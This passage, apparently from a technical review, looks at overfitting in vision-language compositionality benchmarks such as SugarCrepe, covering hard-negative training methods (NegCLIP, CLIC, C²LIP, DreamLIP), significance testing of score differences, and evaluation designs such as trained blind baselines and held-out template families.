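They had meant the first of these sets to match the original in acceptance rate, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it did not. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so some poor images got a high rate by luck, and the new pool had more poor images than ImageNet. With 40 new judgements per image, the acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias explained all but 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop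 and gave a slope of 1.01 ± 0.09, meaning that gains on the old test had carried over almost one for one.

Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model of what "harder" means. Each model has a skill s, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

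accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Raising μ lowers every score, and raising σ can bring the scores closer together. But whatever the values of μ and σ, the model with more skill scores higher. A test that is only harder can shrink a gain, but it can't turn it into a loss.

The ImageNet result offers only limited reassurance about compositionality tests. Its new images followed the original collection procedure, so the study could detect tuning to particular images but not reliance on something the procedure itself produces. Hsieh and colleagues' old-style items were also new, and the swap-trained model still gained 26 points on them. A replication of that kind would therefore not have revealed a problem with hard-negative training.

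### Room to improve, scoring rules and subject matter

To allow for the ceiling, one can divide the gain by the number of errors that the control left to remove:

share of errors removed = (trained − control) / (100 − control)

On the old replacement items, the control got 22.9% wrong and the model trained on replacements got 5.5% wrong, so training removed 76% of the errors. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the number of captions per item doesn't affect this percentage, because it changes the error rates before and after training by the same factor. The table gives this percentage for each of Hsieh and colleagues' comparisons in which the training and the test used the same operation.

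| Hard negatives in training | Errors removed, old items | Errors removed, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| Replace, fine-tuned | 76% | 23% |
| Swap, fine-tuned | 82% | 18% |
| Replace, trained from scratch | 64% | 16% |
| Swap, trained from scratch | 81% | 20% |

Lack of room for improvement therefore explains very little. For replacements, the contrast is larger when the ceiling is human accuracy instead of 100%. People score only 95.3% on the old items, so the fine-tuned model closed more than 95% of the gap to human accuracy on those items, compared with 25% on SugarCrepe.

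The measure assumes that remaining errors are equally easy to remove on both tests, which is doubtful when the control starts with far fewer errors on one of them. This is mostly not a problem for the models trained from scratch, because their controls scored about the same on both tests. They scored 69.9% on the old replacements and 69.5% on SugarCrepe's, and 60.0% on the old swaps and 60.3% on SugarCrepe's.

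A stricter scoring rule can make a gain look smaller or larger. Suppose an image generator has to get ten elements of a prompt right, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy on each element rises from 50% to 60%, the share of entirely correct pictures rises only from 0.1% to 0.6%. A rise from 90% to 95% per element raises that share from 35% to 60%. Subtracting the score expected from guessing doesn't correct for this, so the two tests have to be scored the same way before their gains can be compared. Hsieh and colleagues' two test sets share a format, so they don't have this problem.

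Both sets also draw on COCO, which rules out most differences in subject matter. Many other comparisons don't control for this. For example, CE-CLIP gained less on VL-CheckList than on SugarCrepe, but the two tests use different photographs and different methods of making wrong captions.

### What ordinary fine-tuning contributed

The choice of baseline can hide overfitting. Hard-negative training on COCO also exposes CLIP to COCO's photographs and ordinary captions, which alone may change its score. The control separates the swap-trained model's gain over the original CLIP into two parts, shown here in percentage points.

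| Source of the gain | Old swapped items | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO | −2.8 | +7.6 |
| Swapped hard negatives | +25.7 | +5.4 |
| Total gain over the original CLIP | +22.9 | +12.9 |

Only about a fifth of the gain from the hard negatives carried over. Comparing the trained model only with the original CLIP makes the share look like more than half, 12.9 points out of 22.9, but ordinary fine-tuning supplied most of those 12.9 points.

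The split also counts against the idea that SugarCrepe is just a harder test of the same skill. If it were, any training that raised one score should raise the other in a similar ratio. Training with hard negatives added 5.4 points on SugarCrepe and 25.7 on the old items. Ordinary fine-tuning added even more on SugarCrepe, so by the formula for skill and difficulty it should also have added over 20 points on the old items, but the score on those items fell slightly.

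This doesn't prove that SugarCrepe responds to compositionality. Fine-tuning on COCO could have taught CLIP only to prefer the style of COCO's captions to ChatGPT's. Results on swaps give some evidence against this. When Udandarao and colleagues took their blind captioner trained on images and text and trained it further on COCO, its accuracy rose by less than a point on both kinds of swap. But it already scored 74% and 78% without seeing any pictures, so it may have had little left to learn from style.

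### Is a gain of 49 items more than luck?

SugarCrepe has 912 swap items. The control got about 646 right and the swap-trained model about 695, a difference of 49. The standard error of a single score p on n items, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of items to another, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives standard errors of 1.5 points for the control and 1.4 for the trained model. If the two models had answered separate samples of items, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.5² + 1.4²), or about 2.1 points, and the 95% interval for the gain would run from 1.3 to 9.4 points.

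But both models answered the same items, and they will tend to find the same ones easy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a paired test, which uses the difference between the models on each item. Its standard error is

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. The more the models agree about which items are easy, the smaller the error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as that of one model's score. Miller's formula gives the same answer when r is 0.5. If this rule also holds for CLIP models, the interval narrows to between 2.5 and 8.2 points.

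The totals are enough to test whether luck could explain the gain, even without the results for each item. Let b be the number of items that only the trained model gets right and c the number that only the control gets right. The gain, b − c, is 49 items, with a standard error of about √(b + c). The control made 266 errors and the trained model 217, so b + c is at most 483 and the standard error is at most about 22. The gain is therefore at least 2.2 standard errors, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, no matter how the two models' errors overlap.

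The statistical significance of a smaller difference depends on how many items only one of the two models gets right. The swap-trained model beat the replace-trained one on SugarCrepe's swaps by 1.3 points, or 12 items. If there are 30 such items, split 21 to 9, the difference is 2.2 standard errors. If there are 100, split 56 to 44, it is 1.2. The published scores are the same in both cases. The swapped-object items are an even weaker basis for comparing methods, because there are only 246 of them. CE-CLIP scored 2.4 points below NegCLIP on them, a difference of six items.

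Sampling error can't explain why the gain on SugarCrepe is 20 points smaller than on the old items. The standard error of that difference would be about 2.7 points even if we assumed only 912 old swapped items and ignored the pairing.

These calculations treat the items as independent, which is wrong if several come from the same photograph. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error on a reading test. If the standard errors here tripled, the 5.4-point gain would be in doubt, but the 20-point shortfall would still be about 2.5 standard errors. The calculations also leave out variation between training runs, which Wang separates from variation due to the choice of questions. Hsieh and colleagues give one score for each kind of training, though their models trained from scratch show the same pattern.

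### How many old items could artifacts explain?

The size of the shortfall can be used to estimate how common artifacts would have to be. Suppose that artifacts give away the answer on a fraction q of the old items, and that hard-negative training teaches the model to get all of these right. On the remaining items, accuracy rises only by d, the real improvement in the skill. If the control's accuracy is p₀ on both kinds of item, then

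gain = q(1 − p₀) + (1 − q)d

For swaps, p₀ is 0.688 and the observed gain is 0.257. Taking d from SugarCrepe, where the gain was 0.054,

q = (0.257 − 0.054) / (1 − 0.688 − 0.054) ≈ 0.79

So artifacts would have to reveal the answers to about 79% of the old swapped items. The models trained from scratch give almost the same estimate, 76%, as they should if q is a property of the items. The two estimates for replacements, 72% and 57%, agree less well, perhaps because the model trained from scratch learned only some of the artifacts.

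So far this only restates the shortfall in another form. But the calculation also predicts something that played no part in it. A text-only model that recognises the same artifacts would get the fraction q right and guess on the rest, so its accuracy on the old swaps would be

q + (1 − q)/2 ≈ 0.89

If SugarCrepe were merely harder, there would be no reason for a text-only model to do well on the old items.

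Text-only models have been scored on the original ARO and CREPE, which use similar rules but different captions. Lin and colleagues list results for several of these models, including Vera. The best scores are 87.6% on ARO's relations and 82.6% on its attributes.

Vera's score of 70.8% on CREPE's swaps can't be compared directly with the predicted 89%, because those items have six captions, so guessing gives 16.7% instead of 50%. If Vera either recognises the answer or guesses, its score corresponds to about 82% on two captions. If it instead compares the correct caption with each of the five wrong ones, and its errors are independent, it must get each comparison right about 93% of the time. The prediction lies between these two figures. For replacements, the model predicts 86%, and the best text-only score on CREPE, 55.4%, converts to between 73% and 89%. These matches are rough, and a direct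 test would run a text-only model on the COCO items.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. One of them, that SugarCrepe has no artifacts of its own, is false. Udandarao and colleagues' blind captioners scored between 72% and 79% on its swaps. BLIP scored 77.1% when Lin and colleagues gave it random noise instead of the picture, slightly more than the 76.2% that the swap-trained CLIP scored with the picture. The 5.4-point gain on SugarCrepe may therefore include no real improvement. That would barely change q, which rises only from 0.79 to 0.82 when d is set to zero.

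An error in the other direction would matter more. Contrary to the model's assumption, the skill may have improved more on the old items than on SugarCrepe if the old rules produced some swaps that are easier to check against the picture. If the real improvement on the old items was 15 points, q falls to 0.66 and the predicted text-only score falls to 83%, which is also compatible with the ARO results. Artifacts would still account for most of the gain, but the exact share is uncertain.

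The other two assumptions are simplifications. If the control already used some artifacts, its accuracy on those items would be higher than p₀, so there would be less to gain on each one and q would have to be larger. Real artifacts also vary in strength, so a model may get an item right partly because the wrong caption is odd and partly because it doesn't fit the picture.

### What each explanation predicts

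| Explanation | Control's score on the successor | What happens to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Less room to improve | Closer to the ceiling | Fewer points, but a similar share of errors removed |
| Stricter scoring rule | Usually lower | Similar to the old gain once both tests use the same rule |
| Sampling error | About the same | Changes with a new sample of items, and its margin of error includes the old gain |
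| Different subject matter | Lower on the unfamiliar material | Returns when familiar material is used, even if the wrong captions are made in a new way |
| Harder version of the same skill | Lower | Shrinks for all kinds of training, without reversing the order of the models |
| Overfitting to the construction rule | Need not be lower | Shrinks most for models trained with that rule, and may become a loss |

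Hsieh and colleagues' results fit the last row best. The fine-tuned control scored at least as high on SugarCrepe as on the old items, and the gain that shrank came from hard negatives made by the old rules.

The last two rows are hard to tell apart when a study reports only finished models. A reversed ranking rules out the explanation that the second test is merely harder, but it doesn't show that training caused the reversal. For example, ALBEF and XVLM, which had no hard-negative training, beat CLIP on SugarCrepe but lost to it on SugarCrepe++. Attributing a reversal to a training method requires a matched control's scores on both tests.

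## Which training methods improve several tests at once?

A method that teaches composition should raise scores on tests built in different ways without making the model worse at what it could already do. DAC-LLM beat CLIP on SugarCrepe but scored well below it on SugarCrepe++. Peleg and colleagues found that it was also 12 points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet and 11 points worse at finding the right COCO caption for an image. Two newer methods, from 2025 and 2026, beat a matched control on both SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++, but neither has results on a large test with two images per item.

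Retrieval scores are useful for detecting damage, but better retrieval does not by itself show better composition. In *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, Guo and Wray (2026) showed this with first-person kitchen videos. Their benchmark gives half credit each for the right verb and the right noun, so "wash onion" gets half marks for a video of someone cutting an onion. They kept a trained model fixed and adjusted its scores based on how often each verb–noun pair had appeared in the training data. Retrieval improved, but the model got hardly any better at telling "cut onion" from "cut tomato" or "wash onion".

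### How CLIC makes its training examples

The 2025 method is CLIC (Compositionally-aware Learning in CLIP), by Peleg and colleagues. It starts from photographs with machine-written captions several sentences long, in which the first sentence usually sums up the picture and the others describe details. A program then makes each training example in four steps:

1. It picks two photographs at random and joins them into one image.
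2. It joins the first sentences of their captions into one correct caption, and makes another by reversing the order of the two sentences.
3. It makes two more correct captions from the remaining sentences, using one sentence about each photograph.
4. It makes a hard negative by exchanging a word from one first sentence with a word from the other, of the same part of speech where possible.

If one photograph in a pair shows a dog chasing a cat and the other shows a horse eating grass, the hard negative might be "The horse is chasing the cat. The dog is eating the grass." Swapping words between unrelated scenes nearly always makes the caption false, while swapping words within one scene often leaves it true. For example, a salad with celery and onion is also a salad with onion and celery. Random pairing also adds variety, because a million photographs can form about half a trillion pairs.

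CLIC applies the ordinary contrastive loss to all four correct captions. A second loss compares each of them with the hard negative, using log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)), the formula that approximates NegCLIP's loss. A true sentence about a small detail therefore has to outscore a false caption that sums up the whole image. The model could still lower this loss by detecting edits, because only false captions contain exchanged words, but it also has to learn that very different sentences can fit the same image. Another term pulls together the text vectors of the two captions that differ only in sentence order. Every second training step is ordinary CLIP training on single photographs. CLIC changes only the text network.

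### CLIC compared with plain fine-tuning

The table groups models by the images used for fine-tuning. Models in the LAION rows were fine-tuned on about a million web photographs with captions written by CogVLM, a vision-language model. Plain fine-tuning uses the same photographs one at a time, with one sentence each and no hard negatives. Peleg and colleagues trained a simplified version of NegCLIP themselves for the LAION rows. The retrieval columns give the share of searches with a correct result among the top five. All figures are percentages.

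| Model | SugarCrepe: replace | SugarCrepe: swap | SugarCrepe++: replace | SugarCrepe++: swap | COCO: find caption | COCO: find image | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0 | 62.7 | 69.5 | 45.7 | 74.1 | 54.6 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP, COCO | 85.4 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 56.4 | 83.6 | 72.2 | 60.9 |
| CLIC, COCO | 83.8 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 52.9 | 82.9 | 68.2 | 62.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning, LAION | 80.7 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 49.8 | 76.4 | 60.4 | 62.1 |
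| NegCLIP, LAION | 80.9 | 70.7 | 67.9 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 59.7 | 61.0 |
| CLIC, LAION | 84.0 | 73.7 | 75.6 | 61.1 | 75.9 | 60.0 | 61.7 |

Compared with plain fine-tuning on LAION, CLIC gained 3.3 points on SugarCrepe's replacements and 4.9 on its swaps, and 6.0 and 11.3 points on those of SugarCrepe++. That is 16 to 17% fewer errors on SugarCrepe and 20 to 23% fewer on SugarCrepe++. Overfitting to SugarCrepe would have produced larger gains there than on SugarCrepe++. Familiarity with COCO can't explain the gains either, because this version of CLIC did not train on COCO.

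Plain fine-tuning improved retrieval just as much as CLIC did, so the gain is not due to CLIC. There is also some doubt about whether CLIC preserves retrieval. Peleg and colleagues reported that a CLIC model based on CLIP B/16 improved at finding captions, from 76.2% to 77.6%, but Pham and colleagues found a fall from 76.7% to 71.9%. Both groups evidently tested the same model, since their compositionality scores match to within 0.2 points. Neither paper explains the difference in retrieval.

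CLIC's advantage over NegCLIP depends on the training data. When both are trained on LAION, CLIC scores 7 to 8 points higher on both parts of SugarCrepe++. When both are trained on COCO, it scores 3 points higher on replacements but 3.5 lower on swaps. The COCO averages over all five types of item are almost equal, at 65.3% and 64.8%. The advantage may be smaller with COCO because its short captions give CLIC fewer separate details to use, but nobody has tested this.

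### Which parts of CLIC matter

Peleg and colleagues also added CLIC's parts one at a time. Adding the hard negative to training on joined images raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 68.2% to 73.2%, but lowered accuracy on SugarCrepe++'s replacements from 69.8% to 68.7%. Adding the extra correct captions then raised accuracy on those replacements to 74.2%. Most of that improvement came from the sentences about details, and reversing the sentence order contributed little. They didn't test a version with the extra correct captions but no hard negative, so the experiment can't show whether CLIC needs its hard negatives.

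Adding the extra captions lowered success at finding COCO captions from 73.9% to 61.3%, and only the alternating steps of ordinary training restored it. They also weakened comparisons between texts. The text-only version of SugarCrepe++ checks whether the vectors of the two correct captions are closer to each other than to the vector of the wrong one. On this test, plain fine-tuning on LAION scored 69.2% on replacements and 35.9% on swaps, while CLIC scored 60.1% and 27.9%. Two captions can both match an image well without being close to each other, so this weakness matters more for comparing texts than for searching images.

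Retraining only the text network raised accuracy on SugarCrepe++'s swaps by 15 points, compared with 4 points for retraining only the image network. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP's image vectors already record which object has which colour, but the comparison with the text doesn't use this information. However, systems that borrow only CLIP's image network get no benefit from CLIC.

CLIC has done little for tests that change the image as well as the caption. On Winoground, the LAION version raised CLIP's group score from 8.7% to 9.2%, a difference of two items. When Peleg and colleagues applied CLIC to larger models, the Winoground group score fell in four of eight cases. Its gains on SugarCrepe++ were much more consistent. For CLIPS, a large CLIP-style model trained partly on machine-written captions, accuracy on swaps rose from 60.6% to 75.1%, although that comparison has no plain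 fine-tuning control.

### Training on phrases instead of hard negatives

Pham and colleagues improved scores on both benchmarks without hard negatives. A model can match some captions to their pictures by a single distinctive word, so the team also trained on short phrases. A phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match, since other pictures may well contain a couch or something red.

Their method, C²LIP (Concept-centric CLIP), fine-tunes the dual encoder SigLIP on about three million web images with short machine-written captions. A grammar program first finds the noun phrases in each caption. The method combines the text network's output for the words of a phrase into one vector c, and trains the image vector v to match the phrases from its own caption and no others:

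loss = −log σ( z · (τ v · c + b) )

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), z is 1 if the phrase comes from the image's own caption and −1 otherwise, and τ and b are numbers that the model learns.

A second loss compares the phrase with the vector of every image patch, gives the most similar patches the most weight, and trains the weighted sum to match the phrase. For "a black sweater", this should give patches that show the sweater more weight than patches that show other black things. The method uses this step only in training, so the finished model is as fast as SigLIP. Nearly all of the gain on SugarCrepe came from the first loss, and the second added only 0.3 points.

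| Model | SugarCrepe, average | SugarCrepe++: replace | SugarCrepe++: swap | COCO retrieval | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 79.5 | 73.8 | 48.0 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| SigLIP, plain fine-tuning on the same data | 81.7 | 73.5 | 49.8 | 80.3 | 75.9 |
| C²LIP | 85.6 | 79.7 | 55.2 | 82.7 | 73.5 |

Pham and colleagues report a 7.67% relative improvement over SigLIP on SugarCrepe, or 6.1 points. Plain fine-tuning accounts for 2.2 of those points, leaving 3.9 for the new method. The method's largest gain over plain fine-tuning, 7.9 points, was on captions with an added attribute, where a model that can't see the image can score almost perfectly.

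SugarCrepe++ leaves out those items, and C²LIP still beat the control there by 6.2 points on replacements and 5.4 on swaps. In the text-only version of the test, C²LIP gained more than 7 points on both, so it avoids CLIC's weakness in comparing texts.

The results for swaps partly fit the idea behind the method. Accuracy on swapped attributes rose from 57.2% to 66.2%, but accuracy on swapped objects rose by only 1.6 points, or about four items. A noun phrase links a colour to an object but usually doesn't include what one object is doing to another. The 10.8-point gain on replaced relations is harder to explain this way, because most relations lie outside the noun phrases.

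C²LIP also became somewhat worse at classifying images. Its ImageNet accuracy was 2.4 points below the control's, and its accuracy at identifying aircraft types fell from 44.4% to 32.8%. Pham and colleagues attribute the losses to the model's attention to whole scenes, whereas classification usually depends on one main object.

### DreamLIP and exchanged colours

DreamLIP learned from 30 million images with detailed machine-written captions. Its training splits each caption into several short ones, matches them all to the image, and aligns them with parts of it. DreamLIP had the second-highest group score, 13.7%, of the 22 dual encoders that Delisle and Perona tested on CompoSET, where the two images differ in a single detail. A large SigLIP-2 model trained on far more data scored slightly higher.

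DreamLIP also scored 18.6% when two objects exchanged colours, while no other encoder scored above 5.8%. Its 95% interval runs from 14.3% to 22.9%, so it is clearly better than the others but not clearly above the 16.7% expected from guessing. It came first on ColorSwap too, with 61.0% against 45.0% for the next best.

This advantage doesn't extend to other exchanges. DreamLIP scored 3.0% when two objects exchanged materials and 0.3% when they exchanged positions. Its 66.2% on SugarCrepe++ is barely above the 65.1% of OpenAI's CLIP B/16. It handled long captions better than most encoders did. Its CompoSET score was 13.1% with short captions and 13.7% with long ones, while the large SigLIP-2 model's score fell from 14.6% to 12.4%.

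Delisle and Perona suggest that DreamLIP benefits from detailed descriptions and from matching several captions to each image. They had no matched control, such as the same network trained on the same 30 million images with their original captions. DreamLIP's images, captions and loss all differ from those of the other encoders, so any of these could explain its results.

Other results give the explanation some support. Pham and colleagues tested a small DreamLIP model trained from scratch on only three million images. It scored 31.6% on ImageNet, far below CLIP B/16's 68.4%, but it beat CLIP on swapped attributes, by 72.1% to 65.0% on SugarCrepe and by 54.4% to 48.4% on SugarCrepe++.

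The controls for CLIC and C²LIP help to separate the effect of better captions from the effect of how training uses them. Both controls were trained on machine-written captions in the ordinary way and improved only slightly on SugarCrepe++'s swaps. The clear gains came when training matched several sentences or phrases to each image. DreamLIP also does this, so the matching may matter more than the quality of the captions, but only a controlled version of DreamLIP's own training could show whether it does.

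### Why more kinds of hard negatives may not be enough

A theoretical result also gives reason to doubt that ordinary contrastive training will teach composition. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, model a caption as a sequence of words generated from a meaning it shares with the image. They show that, with unlimited training pairs, encoders that minimise the contrastive loss recover this shared meaning. But they also prove that some text encoders reach the same minimum while giving the same vector to certain pairs of true and false captions.

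Suppose an encoder correctly gives "a white cat and a black dog play" and "a black dog and a white cat play" the same vector. Under the theory's assumptions, another encoder can have the same loss but also wrongly give that vector to "a white dog and a black cat play". Chen and colleagues prove similar results for replaced and added words, such as "flowers" and "no flowers".

An intuitive reason is that the loss depends only on captions that occur in training, so an encoder can mishandle any other caption without raising it. If the data contains many pictures of white dogs with black cats, confusing them with black dogs and white cats raises the loss, so the problem should be worst for rare combinations. The theorems show only that such encoders exist, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which kind of encoder training will produce.

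Training with hard negatives rules out encoders that ignore the changes made in those negatives, but the remaining encoders may still ignore a further change. Chen and colleagues therefore propose editing captions twice. They added twice-edited captions to the training of NegCLIP and TripletCLIP, each on two datasets, and report average gains of 0.9 to 2.1 points, but recalculating the averages from their results for the seven types of edit gives 0.4 to 2.9 points. The tests used the same kinds of edit as the training and included no paraphrases, so the gains could also come from detecting edits.

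In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could separate the vectors of original SugarCrepe captions from those of edited ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. Hard-negative training raised this separation from about 1.0 to about 1.9 for all three kinds of edit. By the usual definition of the measure, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 75% to 97%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder had been ignoring the edits before this training. The same doubt applies here, because a text network that had only learned to detect edits would produce the same result.

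### Models that read the image and text together

Generative vision-language models, unlike dual encoders, process the image and caption together, so they can check the image for details the caption mentions.

Pham and colleagues connected SigLIP's image network, unchanged, to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. SigLIP alone scored 48.0% on SugarCrepe++'s swaps, and the combined model scored 55.4%, about the same as C²LIP on its own. Using C²LIP's image network instead raised the combined score to 57.8%, so some of the benefit of C²LIP's training carried over to the combined model.

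Delisle and Perona tested three commercial models on a sample of 200 CompoSET items. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5%, three times that of the best dual encoder. Two smaller models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 13.0% and 12.0%. With 200 items, the 95% margin of error for Sonnet's score is about 7 points either way.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those of dual encoders. Each item required four choices between two captions or two images. A model that guessed would get all four right on one item in 16 (6.3%), compared with one in six for dual encoders, so the smaller models' scores don't necessarily mean they did worse than guessing. The order of the options also had a large effect. When choosing an image for a caption, Gemini was right 76.5% of the time if the correct image came first and 30.0% if it came second. Delisle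 and Perona therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

Models stronger than these three are now available, so 42.5% is not the limit for joint reading. The older GPT-4.1 had already scored far higher on Winoground, though the two pictures in each Winoground pair usually differ much more.

Reading the image and text together takes far more computation when there are many images to search. A dual encoder can compute the vectors for a million images once and compare them with every new query, whereas a generative model has to process each image again for each query. A generative model can still check a dual encoder's shortlist, but it can't recover an image that the dual encoder left out.

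## How can an evaluation be designed to reveal overfitting?

Other researchers discovered most of the overfitting described so far only when they built a successor test. For ARO, that took a year. Benchmark designers and developers can look for overfitting sooner, using checks that differ in how much work they take and which causes they can detect.

### Training a blind model on the test itself

An ordinary blind baseline is a model that answers the questions without seeing the picture and without training on the test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) advises designers who are about to release a test to first train the blind model on part of it.

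They split the questions at random into five parts and fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four parts. They then score it on the fifth, and repeat this until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score s(x) is the probability the model gives the correct option. For a numerical question, s(x) measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The average of s(x) estimates how much of the benchmark a model could answer from the text alone, and a question with a high s(x) is suspect.

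The table compares these averages with the same model's scores before training. All scores are out of 100, and the gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Blind, untrained | Blind, trained on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice questions only | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| CV-Bench (images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
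| MMStar (images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (images, many academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, generate their questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. A model that hasn't trained on the benchmark has no basis for favoring these answers, but it can learn to favor them by training on four-fifths of the questions.

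A trained blind baseline is a stricter check than an untrained one. An untrained blind model scores about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so neither benchmark looks exploitable. Training shows that VSI-Bench is much more exploitable than MMStar.

However, the size of the gain doesn't reveal every blind shortcut. On MMMU, training added almost nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Those answers probably came from knowledge GPT-4o already had, so designers also need to test a strong model without that training.

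No model under evaluation should have seen the test's answers. But a developer can teach a model the test's regularities without copying any test items, by generating training data from the same templates. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about different rooms, then fine-tuned a video model on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A high score after such training shows that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't show that any published model uses it.

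All five rounds of the check took only about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. For templated tests, a simpler program that uses hand-chosen statistics trains in seconds and can show the designer what went wrong. On questions about object size, this program relied almost entirely on the typical size of each kind of object. Dishwashers, for example, vary so little that their size can be guessed without the video.

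None of the benchmarks in the audit uses pairs of captions, but a designer could easily adapt the method by giving the blind model both captions and training it to pick the correct one. The designer should keep all items from one photograph in the same part, because the same original caption may be correct in several items and the model could memorise it. For VSI-Bench, keeping each room's questions together lowered the language model's gain only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

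Training doesn't help a text-only model find a shortcut that involves the picture, such as matching the second word of the caption to the object on the left.

### Removing the biased items

Brown and colleagues also use the item scores to prune a benchmark. Their program removes a batch of the questions with the highest s(x), trains the blind model again on the rest, and repeats. It has to retrain because each deletion changes which of the remaining answers are predictable. It stops when it reaches the designer's limit on deletions or when no remaining score is above a chosen threshold.

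The evaluation compares a model's score with the video to its score without it. A wider gap means that more of the score depends on the video. The table shows this gap for the video model trained on the 10,000 templated questions.

| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions left | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,130 | 12.4 |
| Random removal | about 2,360 | 12.2–12.4 |
| Automatic pruning within each question type | about 2,360 | 14.1–14.7 |
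| Filters written by hand | 2,362 | 16.7 |

The released version of the pruned benchmark uses the hand-written filters, not the automatic procedure. The model's blind score on this version is still 32.0, down from 44.7, so shortcuts remain.

This pruning removed more than half of the questions and changed what the benchmark measures. It removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Which questions are flagged also depends on the blind model. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with another language model of similar size, only 60% of the 1,000 most suspect questions were the same. SugarCrepe's filtering had the same weakness. Item scores are therefore more useful for finding faults in templates, so that the designer can rewrite them, than for deciding which items to delete.

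### A grid of training edits and test edits

A developer can test how much a gain depends on training and test edits being of the same kind by training one model on each kind of edit and testing every model on every kind. Kamath and colleagues report results for a small grid of this type. The table gives augmented accuracy (the share of items on which both true captions outscore the false one), with the gain over CLIP in brackets.

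| Model | Replacement test | Swap test |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| Trained on replacements | 59.0 (+12.2) | 55.6 (+6.0) |
| Trained on swaps | 51.6 (+4.8) | 61.9 (+12.3) |

The matched gains are more than twice the unmatched ones. To measure the benefit of a match, take the matched model's lead on each test and average the two:

matching effect = ½ [(59.0 − 51.6) + (61.9 − 55.6)] ≈ 6.9 points

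Each bracket compares two models on the same items, so differences in difficulty between the tests cancel out. If one kind of training is better overall, its advantage raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount. The baseline also cancels out, which is useful because the table includes only the original CLIP and no matched control.

So more than half of each 12-point gain depended on practising the right kind of edit. This could be overfitting, but replacements and swaps may also require different skills. To distinguish between these explanations, the grid should also vary how the captions were made. When Hsieh and colleagues trained a model on replaced words, the gain carried over in full to swaps made by the old rules. Only about a fifth of it remained on SugarCrepe's captions, a drop that a grid varying only the kind of edit would have missed.

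A fuller grid could use SugarCrepe's seven types of edit, which Chen and colleagues say cover the cases in most other research. Training one model for each type and one matched control, three times each to measure how much results vary by chance, would take 24 runs. That is practical for fine-tuning CLIP but not for training large models from scratch.

A grid can't reveal an artifact that all its cells share. If people write every correct caption and one language model writes every wrong one, a model that recognises the difference in style will improve in every cell.

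### Holding back whole families of templates

A random split of templated items puts the same templates in training and testing. A stricter split keeps a whole family of templates out of training. What counts as a family depends on the suspected shortcut. In the example of the cup and the ball, the held-back family would need sentences with a different word order, not just new colours and objects.

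Testing on held-back items can still miss a failure if those items differ from the training items in only one way. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT to reason about numbers, for example that a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2 years and can't have lasted less than 5. No template appeared in both training and testing, and after 10,000 training examples the model seemed to have learned the task.

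Rozen and colleagues then trained the model on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges, this time keeping the templates the same so that only the numbers changed. Even after 20,000 examples, accuracy stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, although the model did much better on new sentences with numbers from the training range. They suspect that it had mostly memorised which number was larger in each pair.

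Their second task gave a different result. The model had to recognise that "lending Italy some land" means the same as "lending some land to Italy". It did well on verbs it had not seen in training, but a model trained on simple sentences did worse on complex ones than a model trained on complex sentences. Developers therefore need to vary wording, vocabulary and complexity separately, and passing a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

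The developer must also not use the held-back family to choose between versions of the model, because a score used to pick the best version is no longer a fair estimate. The developer should choose the version using one family and compute the final score on another that nobody has looked at.

The main cost is statistical. Items from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand unrelated items. If n items come in groups of m per template, and ρ is the correlation between results for two items from the same template, then

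effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

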